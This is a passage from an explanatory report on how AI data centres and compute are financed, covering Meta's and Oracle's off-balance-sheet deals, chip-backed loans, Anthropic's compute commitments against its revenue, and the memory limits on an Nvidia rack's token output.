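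Meta can decline to renew its lease at the end of each four-year period, in 2033, 2037, 2041 or 2045. On its own, this right would make the bonds very risky, because a two-gigawatt data centre in rural Louisiana has few possible tenants. So Meta also gave a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years, which covers all four dates. If Meta leaves and the campus has lost too much value, Meta pays the venture a sum that depends on what the campus is then worth, up to a limit. If Meta renews every time, it pays rent until the bonds mature in 2049.

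The later project in El Paso, Texas, gives a better idea of the sums. Meta says its guarantees there have a threshold of about $13 billion, which falls over time. If the threshold had dropped to $10 billion when Meta left, and the site was worth $6 billion, Meta would owe about $4 billion, provided the contract's other conditions were met. The starting threshold is slightly more than the $12.5 billion of bonds funding the project. The borrower repays those bonds in instalments, so the guarantee can shrink as the debt does.

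S&P rated the Louisiana bonds A+, one step below Meta's own rating. The guarantee is limited and conditional, so lenders carry some risk, but they are mostly relying on Meta's credit.

### What Meta's balance sheet shows

The $27.3 billion doesn't appear as debt on Meta's balance sheet. Meta records its 20% stake as an investment. When the lease begins, Meta will also record a liability for the rent it has committed to pay. But this is an operating lease of only four years, so Meta can leave out the rent for the 16 years of possible renewals unless it is reasonably certain to renew.

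Leaving out the venture's debt is more controversial. Under American accounting rules, a company has to include such a venture in its own accounts if it directs the activities that most affect the venture's results and could also gain or lose a significant amount from the venture. Meta could clearly lose a lot. It reports a maximum exposure of $45.95 billion in its annual report, according to IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion piece in a trade magazine for bankers. Meta's case therefore depends on the claim that it doesn't direct the activities that matter most.

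That claim is debatable. Blue Owl holds 80% of the venture, but Meta manages the construction and the property, pays for large overruns and is the only tenant. Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the accounts but listed the decision as a critical audit matter, a label for judgements that were especially hard to check. In February 2026, Moody's warned more generally that hyperscalers' disclosures "may not show the full picture" of what the companies owe.

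Meta pays extra interest to keep the debt separate. Its own bonds due in 2053 yielded 5.44% at the time, 1.14 percentage points less than Beignet's. On $27.3 billion, the difference is about $310 million a year. findvalue23 puts the extra cost at around $6.5 billion over the life of the bonds, assuming none of the debt is repaid before they mature. The price of Beignet's bonds also jumped by about 10% when trading began, which suggests investors would have accepted a lower rate.

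Meta had no urgent need to hide debt. In mid-2026 it had $90.3 billion of cash and securities and $83.7 billion of debt, according to Longport. findvalue23 thinks Meta wanted to protect its credit rating so that it could borrow more cheaply later. Meta said that short leases gave it flexibility. That flexibility has value whatever the accounting treatment, because nobody knows what kind of data centre AI will need in 2037. If the site loses value, the lease and guarantee limit Meta's loss, though the limit is high, whereas as owner it would bear the whole loss.

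IFR doubted that other deals could safely copy this one, because another auditor might reach a different decision. Meta did much the same thing again five months later in El Paso, this time with BlackRock:

| | Louisiana | El Paso |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 2025 | July 2026 |
| Owner of 80% | Blue Owl funds | BlackRock funds |
| Development cost | $27 billion | $14 billion |
| Size | 2.1 gigawatts | about 1 gigawatt |
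| Bonds | $27.3 billion, due 2049 | $12.5 billion, due 2048 |
| Spread over US government debt | about 2.25 points (expected before the sale) | 2.875 points |

Meta put land and half-finished buildings worth $2.3 billion into the venture that owns the data centre, and BlackRock put in $4.9 billion of cash. Meta then took out $1 billion, which left $6.2 billion in the venture, about a fifth of it Meta's.

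Investors were less keen the second time. They ordered about $20 billion of the El Paso bonds, only 1.6 times the amount on sale, according to 金融界's *140亿美元落地得州数据中心园区！Meta(META.US)拉上资管巨头贝莱德(BLK.US)，再掀AI基建军备赛* (2026). Large borrowers usually aim for orders worth several times the amount on sale. The bankers could not get the spread below their opening offer, which is unusual for investment-grade bonds. Meta had to pay more to borrow, but the sale raised $273 million more than planned, and the bonds rose in early trading.

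The five biggest American technology companies have $1.65 trillion of off-balance-sheet obligations, according to a study by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei cited in *BlackRock raises $12bn for Meta's El Paso data centre* (Stanciuc, 2026). Meta has raised its plan for the Louisiana site to $50 billion and five gigawatts, according to *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

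Oracle also borrows through other companies. In October 2025, banks prepared $38 billion of loans for two data centres in Texas and Wisconsin that Oracle would rent. The borrower was the developer, Vantage Data Centers, so the debt isn't Oracle's, but Vantage has to repay it from Oracle's rent.

### Loans secured on chips

AI chips are harder to finance than data centre buildings. They lose value much faster, so lenders want their money back sooner, but most bond investors prefer to lend for longer. JP Morgan estimates that the chips may need over $2 trillion of funding in the next five years, according to the Bank of England.

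One solution is a loan secured on the chips, which lets lenders seize them if the borrower stops paying. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced a $20 billion package of this kind in October 2025. As findvalue23 describes it, a separate company would buy Nvidia chips with $12.5 billion of debt and $7.5 billion from shareholders, then lease them to xAI for five years. Lenders would earn about 12.5%. Nvidia put in about $2 billion, helping to fund the purchase of its own chips.

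Chips are risky collateral because nobody knows how fast they will lose value. A borrower who takes a loan for 90% of the chips' price and repays it evenly over five years still owes 54% of that price after two years. If the chips lose value evenly over six years, they are then worth 67% of their original price, enough to cover the loan. If they lose it over three years, they are worth only 33%, and a lender who seized them would lose money.

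Lenders deal with this partly by looking at who will rent the chips. CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, has borrowed heavily against contracts with its customers. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave*, reports that one of the company's loans advances 90% against contracts believed to be Microsoft's but only 75% against those believed to be OpenAI's. Another loan, worth $8.5 billion, is rated investment grade and reportedly relies on contracts with Meta. CoreWeave was preparing to borrow about $4.5 billion more in late November, also against a Meta contract, at a yield of 7–7.5%.

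That is about five points less than xAI's lenders wanted a year earlier. The loans differ in other ways, but the security is much the same, and the main difference seems to be Meta's promise to pay. Meta pays only for computing that CoreWeave delivers, so if CoreWeave is late or fails to deliver, its lenders can't simply demand payment from Meta.

### How losses could spread

The Bank of England's November report calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". El Paso is an example of the complexity, because its tenant is also a part-owner and guarantor, and its majority owner also invests in a sister project's bonds. The financing is circular when suppliers invest in their own customers, as Nvidia did with xAI. It is opaque because much of it depends on leases and guarantees that are hard to add up from the accounts.

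The Bank of England added up the financial commitments of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and reached just over $4 trillion. Faisal (2026) explains in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* that the total includes existing debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and promises of backup funding, and that it is not an estimate of losses. Alphabet's purchase commitments alone would make up almost a quarter of it. The total therefore shouldn't be compared with the companies' debts in earlier years, but it is a useful measure of how much they have promised on the assumption that AI will keep growing.

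Losses could begin with disappointing revenue at an AI developer. Investors would expect less from the companies that rent computing to it, so those companies' shares would fall and their borrowing costs would rise. This has already happened to Oracle on a small scale. The hyperscalers now depend on outside money for part of their capital spending, so higher borrowing costs would give them a reason to cut that spending. Their suppliers would then lose orders, and some of those suppliers also have debts.

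Losses would spread beyond the technology industry through investors. The same funds may own Nvidia shares, Oracle bonds and loans to data centres, and all three could fall together. Hedge funds that had borrowed to buy shares would have to sell assets, perhaps government bonds, to repay their lenders. Ordinary companies would then pay more to borrow. The lending has also spread well beyond investment-grade bonds. AI companies made up only 1% of the American high-yield bond market at the end of 2025, but they accounted for 41% of new high-yield bonds, excluding refinancing, in the first part of 2026. AI's share of private credit (lending by investment funds instead of banks) rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025.

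In July, the Bank of England modelled how badly this could hurt the UK. It assumed that American shares fell by 45% over six quarters and that companies' borrowing spreads widened by 3.5 percentage points. In that scenario, British output fell by 2.2%, with about half of the damage coming from more expensive credit and 36% from lower share prices. The Bank had already tested British banks against a worse scenario and found that they would cope. Government bond markets kept working in the July scenario, but the Bank warned that the consequences could be more serious if they came under pressure too.

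A milder version took place in November 2026, when companies on the Nasdaq, the American stock exchange that lists many technology firms, lost more than $4 trillion of market value in a week. Some hedge funds reduced their borrowing, which made the falls worse, but other markets were little affected and prices partly recovered. This is reassuring about falls in share prices, but it is weaker evidence about defaults, because no large AI borrower defaulted.

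### The telecoms comparison

People who worry about AI debt often compare it with the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. Companies such as WorldCom and Global Crossing borrowed heavily to build fibre-optic networks because they expected internet traffic to grow even faster than it did. Meanwhile, engineers found ways to send many more signals down each fibre. Prices collapsed, much of the cable lay unused for years, and both companies went bankrupt in 2002. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel had lent customers money to buy their products, so they lost the sales and some of the loans.

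AI spending resembles the fibre-optic boom in some ways. Companies are taking on debt that lasts decades to meet demand they can only guess at, and some suppliers are financing their customers' purchases. Algorithmic progress could also leave companies with more chips than they can use, as better optics did with cables, if it cuts the compute each answer needs by more than demand grows.

So far, demand has grown faster. Much of the fibre had carried no traffic when prices collapsed, whereas AI chips are in short supply and customers rent even old ones. Microsoft still couldn't meet demand in October, even though its engineers had got much more work out of each computer. The shortage means that today's equipment is earning money, though it doesn't prove that there will be enough demand in 2030.

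The borrowers are also stronger. Many of the telecoms companies were young and made little profit, while most of the hyperscalers are rated AA- or higher and have little debt for their size. These companies could lose a great deal on AI and still repay their lenders. This argument is much weaker for Oracle and CoreWeave, which depend on a few customers and have less other income.

The effect of a crash also depends on what it would leave behind. Fibre lasts for decades, so later internet companies could cheaply use cables that others had paid for. AI data centres would leave buildings, power connections and chips. The chips would age quickly, but they would still work for a few years, and a new owner could buy them cheaply. A wave of defaults would therefore slow the growth of compute without removing much of what already exists.

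### What dearer debt does to the cost of compute

High interest rates alone would slow building less than one might expect. Bernstein's one-gigawatt site costs $39.5 billion to build, and depreciation and electricity come to $7.9 billion a year. Borrowing the full construction cost at 5.44%, the yield on Meta's bonds in 2025, would add $2.1 billion in interest in the first year, for a total of $10 billion. At Oracle's current 8.47%, interest would be $3.3 billion and the total $11.2 billion. Compute would cost the weaker borrower about 12% more, a smaller increase than many buyers have had to accept for memory.

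A company has a bigger problem if lenders refuse to lend to it at all, and Oracle is the large company closest to that point. Epoch AI's first-quarter count suggests that Oracle accounts for about 15% of the five companies' combined capital spending. If Oracle had to stop expanding, the other four could use some of the chips and power it would have used, and total growth might not fall by much. OpenAI would suffer more, because it would have to find another company to build what Oracle had promised.

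The wider build-out depends more on whether investors keep lending to the other four. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (December 2025) projected that about half of AI infrastructure spending would need outside money, mostly debt. Since then, analysts have raised their forecasts of hyperscalers' 2028 capital spending from less than $600 billion to over $1 trillion. So far, lenders have provided what the companies asked for, though they have charged somewhat more. Lenders would probably become more cautious about all of these companies if a large AI developer could no longer pay for the computing it had ordered.

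## Anthropic: whether an AI developer's revenue can pay for its computing contracts

Much of the debt behind AI data centres is safe only if AI developers keep paying to use them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one of the largest customers. It has had to publish its accounts because it plans to sell shares on the Nasdaq, and on 2 November it filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with its third-quarter results. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion for the quarter, compared with $1.38 billion a year earlier. Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing.

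Anthropic rents nearly all of the computing capacity it uses, so its capital spending shows almost nothing about the risk it has taken on. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026.

### Third-quarter results

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, after growing 144% in the second. The increase in dollars also shrank, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

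The operating loss makes the quarter look worse than it was. It includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity, and without them Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The net loss of $23.3 billion is even less informative, because most of it arose when notes that investors can convert into shares became more valuable as Anthropic did.

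The cost of compute is a better reason for concern. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, or 58 cents for each dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter. About $5 billion of this was for short-term contracts, which Anthropic says cost "significantly more" than its long-term ones. Even if the premium was only 25%, it came to $1 billion, more than the operating loss.

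Over a longer period, revenue has grown much faster than compute spending. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, Epoch AI, 2026) reports that this spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to almost $40 billion a year at the latest rate. Compute cost 160% of revenue in 2025 and 55% in the first half of 2026. The percentage rose again in the third quarter, but mainly because Anthropic had underestimated demand and had to rent extra computers at short notice.

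### When the $895 billion falls due

The payments stretch to 2045, and half of them fall due by the end of 2030. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) gives the amounts from which this schedule follows:

| Period | Payments due |
|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $378 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $448 billion |

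About $213.8 billion of the total is less firm, because the contracts can still be cancelled or depend on conditions that have not yet been met. Anthropic can't easily get out of the remaining commitments, which total about $682 billion. Some of these contracts are take-or-pay, which means Anthropic pays for the capacity even if it doesn't use it.

The flexible $213.8 billion gives Anthropic limited protection. Only $4.3 billion of it falls due before October 2027, so cancelling would save little in the next year. Some of the conditions also concern the supplier. A $34.9 billion commitment to Lambda, a specialist cloud company, ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its building. Anthropic would then owe nothing, but would also lose computers it was counting on.

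Its contracts with SpaceX are easier to end. Under the first, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors estimates that two such contracts will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, and notice is possible from early 2027. Anthropic could save a lot of money by ending them if demand weakened, but SpaceX could also end them, perhaps before Anthropic's cheaper long-term capacity was ready.

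Some power and data centre contracts run for 20 years, but Anthropic's leases on chips from Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, last only five. Anthropic will have to fill those data centres with several generations of chips or pay for power it doesn't need.

Anthropic expects to pay another $150–175 billion under contracts that have no fixed price, and a filing about a week later raised the main figure to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

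Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it far less than it has committed to pay for computing. In the first nine months of 2026, 79% of its revenue came from customers who pay for what they use, and many of them can leave with little or no notice. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue in June. That is less than two months of revenue at October's rate. Anthropic now offers discounts to companies that commit to minimum spending for several years, which would narrow the gap but also lower the price it gets.

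### How much revenue the contracts need

The $447.5 billion due by the end of 2030 averages $105 billion a year over four and a quarter years. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute and was profitable excluding the donation charge. To keep compute at that share of revenue, it would need average revenue of about $182 billion a year.

At the end of October, Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, was about $81 billion. The table shows what happens if it grows steadily from there at 25% or 50% a year:

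| | 25% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue, October 2026 to December 2030 | $564 billion | $890 billion |
| Average revenue per year | $133 billion | $209 billion |
| Run-rate revenue at the end of 2030 | $205 billion | $439 billion |
| Commitments per dollar of revenue | 79 cents | 50 cents |

Revenue growth of about 42% a year would be just enough to pay for the computing contracts. That is very slow by Anthropic's standards, but very few companies have grown that fast for four years starting from its size.

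Anthropic could miss the target without going bankrupt. Its other costs, excluding the donations, were about a third of its revenue in the third quarter. If that share stayed the same and revenue grew 25% a year, Anthropic would lose around $70 billion by the end of 2030. In September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and a credit line, enough to cover that loss, but the contracts without a fixed price could use up much of what remained. If revenue didn't grow at all, it would total $344 billion over the period, less than the cost of the compute alone.

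The payments also start before most of this growth happens. Anthropic owes $70 billion in the twelve months to September 2027. To keep compute at 58 cents per dollar of revenue, it would need revenue of about $120 billion over the same period, which requires growth of roughly 24% every quarter. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) cites a report that Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $65 billion at the end of July. If that is right, run-rate revenue grew about 25% in the three months to October, which is only just fast enough.

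Cape Fear Advisors project Anthropic's revenue for the same twelve months under two growth assumptions. If revenue keeps growing 47% a quarter, it will total $193.6 billion, and the contracts look easy to afford. If growth keeps slowing as sharply as it did in the third quarter, revenue will total $81.7 billion, which implies almost no growth from October's level. In that case Anthropic would lose about $11 billion, assuming its other costs stayed at their third-quarter level and it bought no compute beyond its commitments. It could afford that loss for a year, but it would probably stop signing new contracts long before it ran out of money.

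Prices could fall too. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, or a tenth. Customers who had broken Anthropic's usage policy accounted for 5–7% of revenue in the first nine months, and Anthropic could lose some of that revenue if it enforces the policy more strictly.

### What usage limits show about demand

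The case for faster growth is that Anthropic has had more demand than it could serve. The company says in its filing that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". According to Axios' *AI's compute wars*, paying customers ran into usage limits and outages in the spring, and Anthropic capped use during peak hours. Anthropic also scheduled training around those hours.

Rationing is good evidence that more computers would have meant more use at the time, but weaker evidence that they would have meant more revenue. Subscribers on a flat monthly fee pay nothing extra for another request, so they may want far more than they would buy at full price. When Anthropic introduced its peak-hour caps, OpenAI said it would double its own limits, so some of the shortage was specific to Anthropic and customers could go elsewhere.

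The $5 billion of short-term compute is better evidence, because Anthropic was willing to pay a high price for extra capacity, presumably expecting customers or research to justify the cost. In addition, most of its revenue comes from customers who pay per token, and they have kept buying more. But all of this is weak evidence about 2029, when rivals will also have more capacity and may charge less for it.

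Anthropic's planned capacity rises from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to more than 15 in 2028, according to *Anthropic’s Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO* (Parekh, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run. At that rate, 15 gigawatts would cost about $128 billion a year, which is at least as much as the commitments suggest. Today's queues could disappear well before Anthropic had filled that much capacity.

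### OpenAI bought earlier

OpenAI has taken a bigger risk relative to its revenue. Its run-rate revenue was just over $40 billion in August, three times as much as a year before, according to You and Bye. It has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*, and its spending has been growing threefold a year. Its commitments came to roughly $750 billion in September, according to *Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026). That is about 19 years of revenue at August's rate, compared with about 11 years at October's rate for Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments.

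Anthropic and OpenAI have argued publicly about how much compute to buy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a developer that bought too much could go bankrupt if demand fell short, and that there was "no hedge on earth" against this. He has accused some competitors of taking reckless risks. OpenAI told investors that its larger supply was an advantage, and Kim argued in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Anthropic would be hurt by having underestimated demand.

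Anthropic ended up renting compute at high prices in the third quarter, which supports Kim's argument. But OpenAI reportedly missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal, which is the kind of shortfall Amodei was worried about. Anthropic is also no longer especially cautious. Its published commitments grew from $517 billion to $895 billion in about two months, though the two totals may not cover quite the same contracts.

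### Why Epoch AI thinks lenders will pay

Developers don't need all this money in advance. Epoch AI's August 2026 study of Anthropic, *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues that outside lenders will provide it.

In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American infrastructure. Its revenue was then running at less than $9 billion a year, so it couldn't have paid from its own income, but Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt that investors had agreed to provide. Bankers arranged much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, so those investors were relying on future growth.

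The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems. As in xAI's chip deal, a separate company borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them out for five years, with the racks as security. Broadcom also guarantees most of the debt, which comes in three layers:

| Layer | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, repaid before B | $6 billion | US government yield plus 1 point | Yes |
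| A2, repaid before B | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B, repaid last | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Broadcom guarantees $30 billion but provides none of that money itself. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and it then covers what the A lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. The B lenders get only what is left. They charge 2.75 percentage points more interest than the A2 lenders because they have no guarantee and are repaid last, so the guarantee alone accounts for only part of the difference.

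The other $15.2 billion pays for five data centres. Each has its own company, which borrows to build it and then rents it to Fluidstack, a cloud company that supplies Anthropic. Google covers part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. The company for one of the sites, Lake Mariner, still pays 7.75% interest on its $3.2 billion of debt, probably because lenders worry about construction delays and the limits of Google's support.

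Epoch AI reasons that if investors would lend this much to a developer with $9 billion of revenue, they should lend more to one with several times that revenue. Broadcom and two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, want to use the same structure for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028.

The November filing mostly supports this for the near term. Anthropic's revenue has continued to grow since the study, and its liquidity is about twice what it owes on its commitments over the next year. Suppliers have also signed much larger contracts. But signed contracts are not necessarily funded, and the debt Epoch AI examined equals less than 6% of Anthropic's present commitments.

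Anthropic added a warning in November that some of its suppliers rely on outside financing, and that contracted capacity could arrive late, cost more or never arrive if that financing fell through. Nscale, another specialist cloud company, has promised only its "best efforts" to find funding. Elon Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost shut for companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. He has an interest in saying so because SpaceX competes with those companies to sell computing. CoreWeave was still preparing to borrow in late November, but it was relying on a contract with Meta.

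These examples suggest that lenders have enough money but want a strong company behind the loan, and there may not be enough such companies. If Broadcom guaranteed 20 gigawatts on the terms of the first deal, its exposure could approach $580 billion. Lenders would be unlikely to treat a guarantee of that size as safe. They would probably need to trust Anthropic more by then, or charge much more for the risk, as the B lenders already do.

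### Suppliers that finance their customers

Broadcom and Google support Anthropic's borrowing because they gain when it uses more TPUs. This is close to circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then buys from the supplier. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic and sell it computing. They also buy its models and compete with it (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

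According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic through convertible notes between 2023 and 2025 and has an option to invest up to $5 billion more. Amazon also provides a credit facility that becomes available as it delivers compute, so Anthropic can borrow from Amazon as its compute bill grows. Google is also an investor, and Anthropic has committed to spend $121.3 billion on Google's cloud. Forlini puts potential financing at $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

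The objection to such deals is that they can create the appearance of demand. If Amazon invests a billion dollars in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on Amazon's computers, Amazon reports a billion dollars of revenue although no outside customer has paid anything. That revenue may then persuade investors to fund more data centres. Lucent's and Nortel's loans to telecoms companies worked in a similar way.

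This described Anthropic fairly well in 2025, when it spent much more on compute than it earned, but it fits much less well now. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had $33.2 billion of revenue and spent $18.8 billion on compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a favourable reading of the accounts, notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Most of the investors' money therefore hasn't gone back to the suppliers. Customers have paid for the computers, though some of those customers are the suppliers themselves.

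Even if the revenue is not circular, Anthropic and its suppliers still face circular risk. If Anthropic failed, Google would lose a customer and the value of its investment, and it might have to pay Fluidstack's rent. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud equals about a fifth of Alphabet's total reported contracted revenue. SpaceX looks even more exposed, because one customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue.

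A milder revenue shortfall would take time to affect AI research. Anthropic has to pay for take-or-pay capacity even if customers don't want it, so it could use the spare chips for experiments and training. Research might even get more compute for a while. The pressure to cut back would come when Anthropic had to decide whether to order the next generation of chips, typically 12 to 18 months before it could use them.

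## One Nvidia rack serving a language model: why memory limits its output

An AI developer sells tokens, so the value of a rack depends on how many tokens it can produce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates that number for the GB200 NVL72, an earlier Nvidia rack than the Vera Rubin. Its 72 chips have 13.4 terabytes of HBM in total. Together they can read 576 terabytes a second from that memory and do 720 quadrillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers.

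The rack in this example runs Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that anyone can download. The model consists of a trillion numbers, called weights, each stored in 4 bits, or half a byte. Together they take up 500 gigabytes, less than 4% of the rack's HBM, but reading them from memory still takes time.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

The rack handles each request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once. For each token, it calculates numbers called keys and values, which it will use when processing later tokens, and stores them in the KV cache. Without the cache, the model would have to process the entire text again before writing each new token. Kimi K2.6 needs about 35 kilobytes of cache per token, or 280 megabytes for a prompt of 8,000 tokens.

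In the second stage, decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For each token, the chips read the weights and the request's whole KV cache from HBM, so they repeat this 1,000 times for a 1,000-token answer.

Epoch AI estimates the length of each stage with a simple rule:

time = the larger of computing time and data-moving time

The rule works because a chip can fetch the next batch of data while calculating with the last one, so the slower activity determines how long the work takes. During prefill, the chips use each weight they fetch for all 8,000 tokens of the prompt, which keeps them busy calculating. During decode, they use each weight for only one token per user. Reading 500 gigabytes at 576 terabytes a second takes 0.87 milliseconds, and with only a few users the processors would spend nearly all of that time waiting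 for data.

### Why a rack serves many users at once

The solution is batching. The rack reads the weights once per step and uses them to write the next token for every user in the batch. For 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers, the work adds up as follows:

- Reading the weights takes 868 milliseconds over the whole answer, however many users there are.
- Reading the KV caches takes about 0.5 milliseconds per user.
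- Computing takes about 1 millisecond per user for the prompt and 0.3 for the answer.

Epoch AI gives the last figure as 0.3 milliseconds in one place and 0.5 in another. The table below uses 0.3, which is what Epoch AI's formula gives for the full 1,000 tokens. The table also assumes that the rack processes the next batch's prompts while it writes the current batch's answers, a common technique called chunked prefill. The rack can do both efficiently at once because processing prompts mainly takes arithmetic, while writing answers mainly takes memory bandwidth.

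| Users in the batch | Moving data | Computing | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 s | 0.13 s | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 500 | 1.12 s | 0.65 s | 447,000 | 890 |
| 870 | 1.30 s | 1.13 s | 667,000 | 770 |
| 1,090 | 1.41 s | 1.42 s | 769,000 | 710 |
| 2,000 | 1.87 s | 2.60 s | 769,000 | 380 |

Going from 100 users to 500 makes the batch only about a fifth slower but quadruples the rack's output. Beyond about 1,090 users, computing takes longer than moving data, and a bigger batch only makes every user wait longer. Epoch AI puts this point at roughly 870 users because it uses the 0.5 figure.

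The table leaves out batches of fewer than 100 because Kimi K2.6 uses only 32 billion of its weights for any one token, so a rack serving a handful of users can skip many of the others. When the rack serves hundreds of users, their tokens together use almost all the weights at each step.

Real systems show the same trade-off. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a November test of the Vera Rubin NVL72 published by MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group. With five requests at a time, the system produced 804 tokens a second, or 161 per request. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929 tokens a second but only 32 per request, and one in ten requests waited more than nine seconds for its first token. A developer can therefore make tokens cheaper by serving more requests at once, as long as customers accept the slower service.

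### Long prompts and coding agents

Users can share the weights, but each has a separate KV cache, which grows with the length of the text. At 128,000 tokens, a length that coding sessions easily reach, Kimi K2.6's cache takes up about 4.5 gigabytes per user. With more than about 110 such users, the rack reads more cached context than weights at every step. *HiKV* (2026) shows that in long-context use of Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, the cache accounts for around 20% of memory traffic with one user and over 90% with 64.

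Epoch AI's calculation seems to suggest the opposite, because in it long prompts make computing the bottleneck at smaller batch sizes. With 25,000-token prompts, bigger batches stop helping at 130 users rather than about 870. During prefill, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the arithmetic for these comparisons grows with the square of the prompt's length, while the cache grows only in proportion to the length.

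But Epoch AI treats every prompt as new, whereas most of the text in an agent's prompts has been processed before. A coding agent reads a file, runs a test and sends the whole history back to the model with a few lines added. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a benchmark built from real coding sessions, found that more than 95% of the text was already in the cache. According to *AgentX*, such long sessions now make up most inference traffic. Downing (2026) reported in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens compared with 1.4 trillion for people, and that most of that was rereading.

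Caching removes most of the prefill arithmetic, but the chips must still read the cache during decode. If 95% of a 25,000-token prompt is already cached, Epoch AI's formulas give about 1 millisecond of computing per user for a 1,000-token answer and about 1.5 milliseconds of reading the cache. Memory is then the bottleneck at any batch size, even before counting the time to read the weights.

The rack also has to store the cache while an agent waits for a test to finish. If HBM fills up, the system deletes old caches and has to recompute them later. Nexithon Technologies describes a benchmark in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius ran 512 coding sessions on a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. With HBM alone, 60% of the prefill work repeated earlier calculations. When the server could also keep caches in flash storage, it produced 3.7 times as many tokens per chip-hour.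 WEKA sells such storage, so it had a reason to choose a favourable benchmark, but the result helps to explain why AI data centres are buying so much flash as well as DRAM.

### How close real chips come to the theory

To estimate how far chips fall short of their advertised speed in practice, Epoch AI compared its predictions with 111 real runs of Kimi K2.5, which seems to have the same basic design as K2.6. The runs came from *InferenceX*, a public collection of tests by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The predictions fit best when Epoch AI assumed that the chips achieved 65% of their rated computing speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds at each step.

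With these corrections, Epoch AI's estimate for the rack falls to 400,000 tokens a second. Epoch AI gives the uncorrected estimate as 610,000 in one place and 640,000 in another. The lower figure is probably right, because it matches the total of 36 billion that Epoch AI gives for all the racks it counts. Both uncorrected figures are below the 769,000 in the table because the full calculation includes details that the simple version skips, such as the arithmetic that chunked prefill can't neatly overlap.

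Low bandwidth makes memory a bigger problem in practice than in theory. At 30% of the rated bandwidth, reading the weights takes 2.9 milliseconds per step instead of 0.87, and reading the caches slows by the same factor. Computing slows less, so it becomes the bottleneck only above 7,000 users, even for short prompts.

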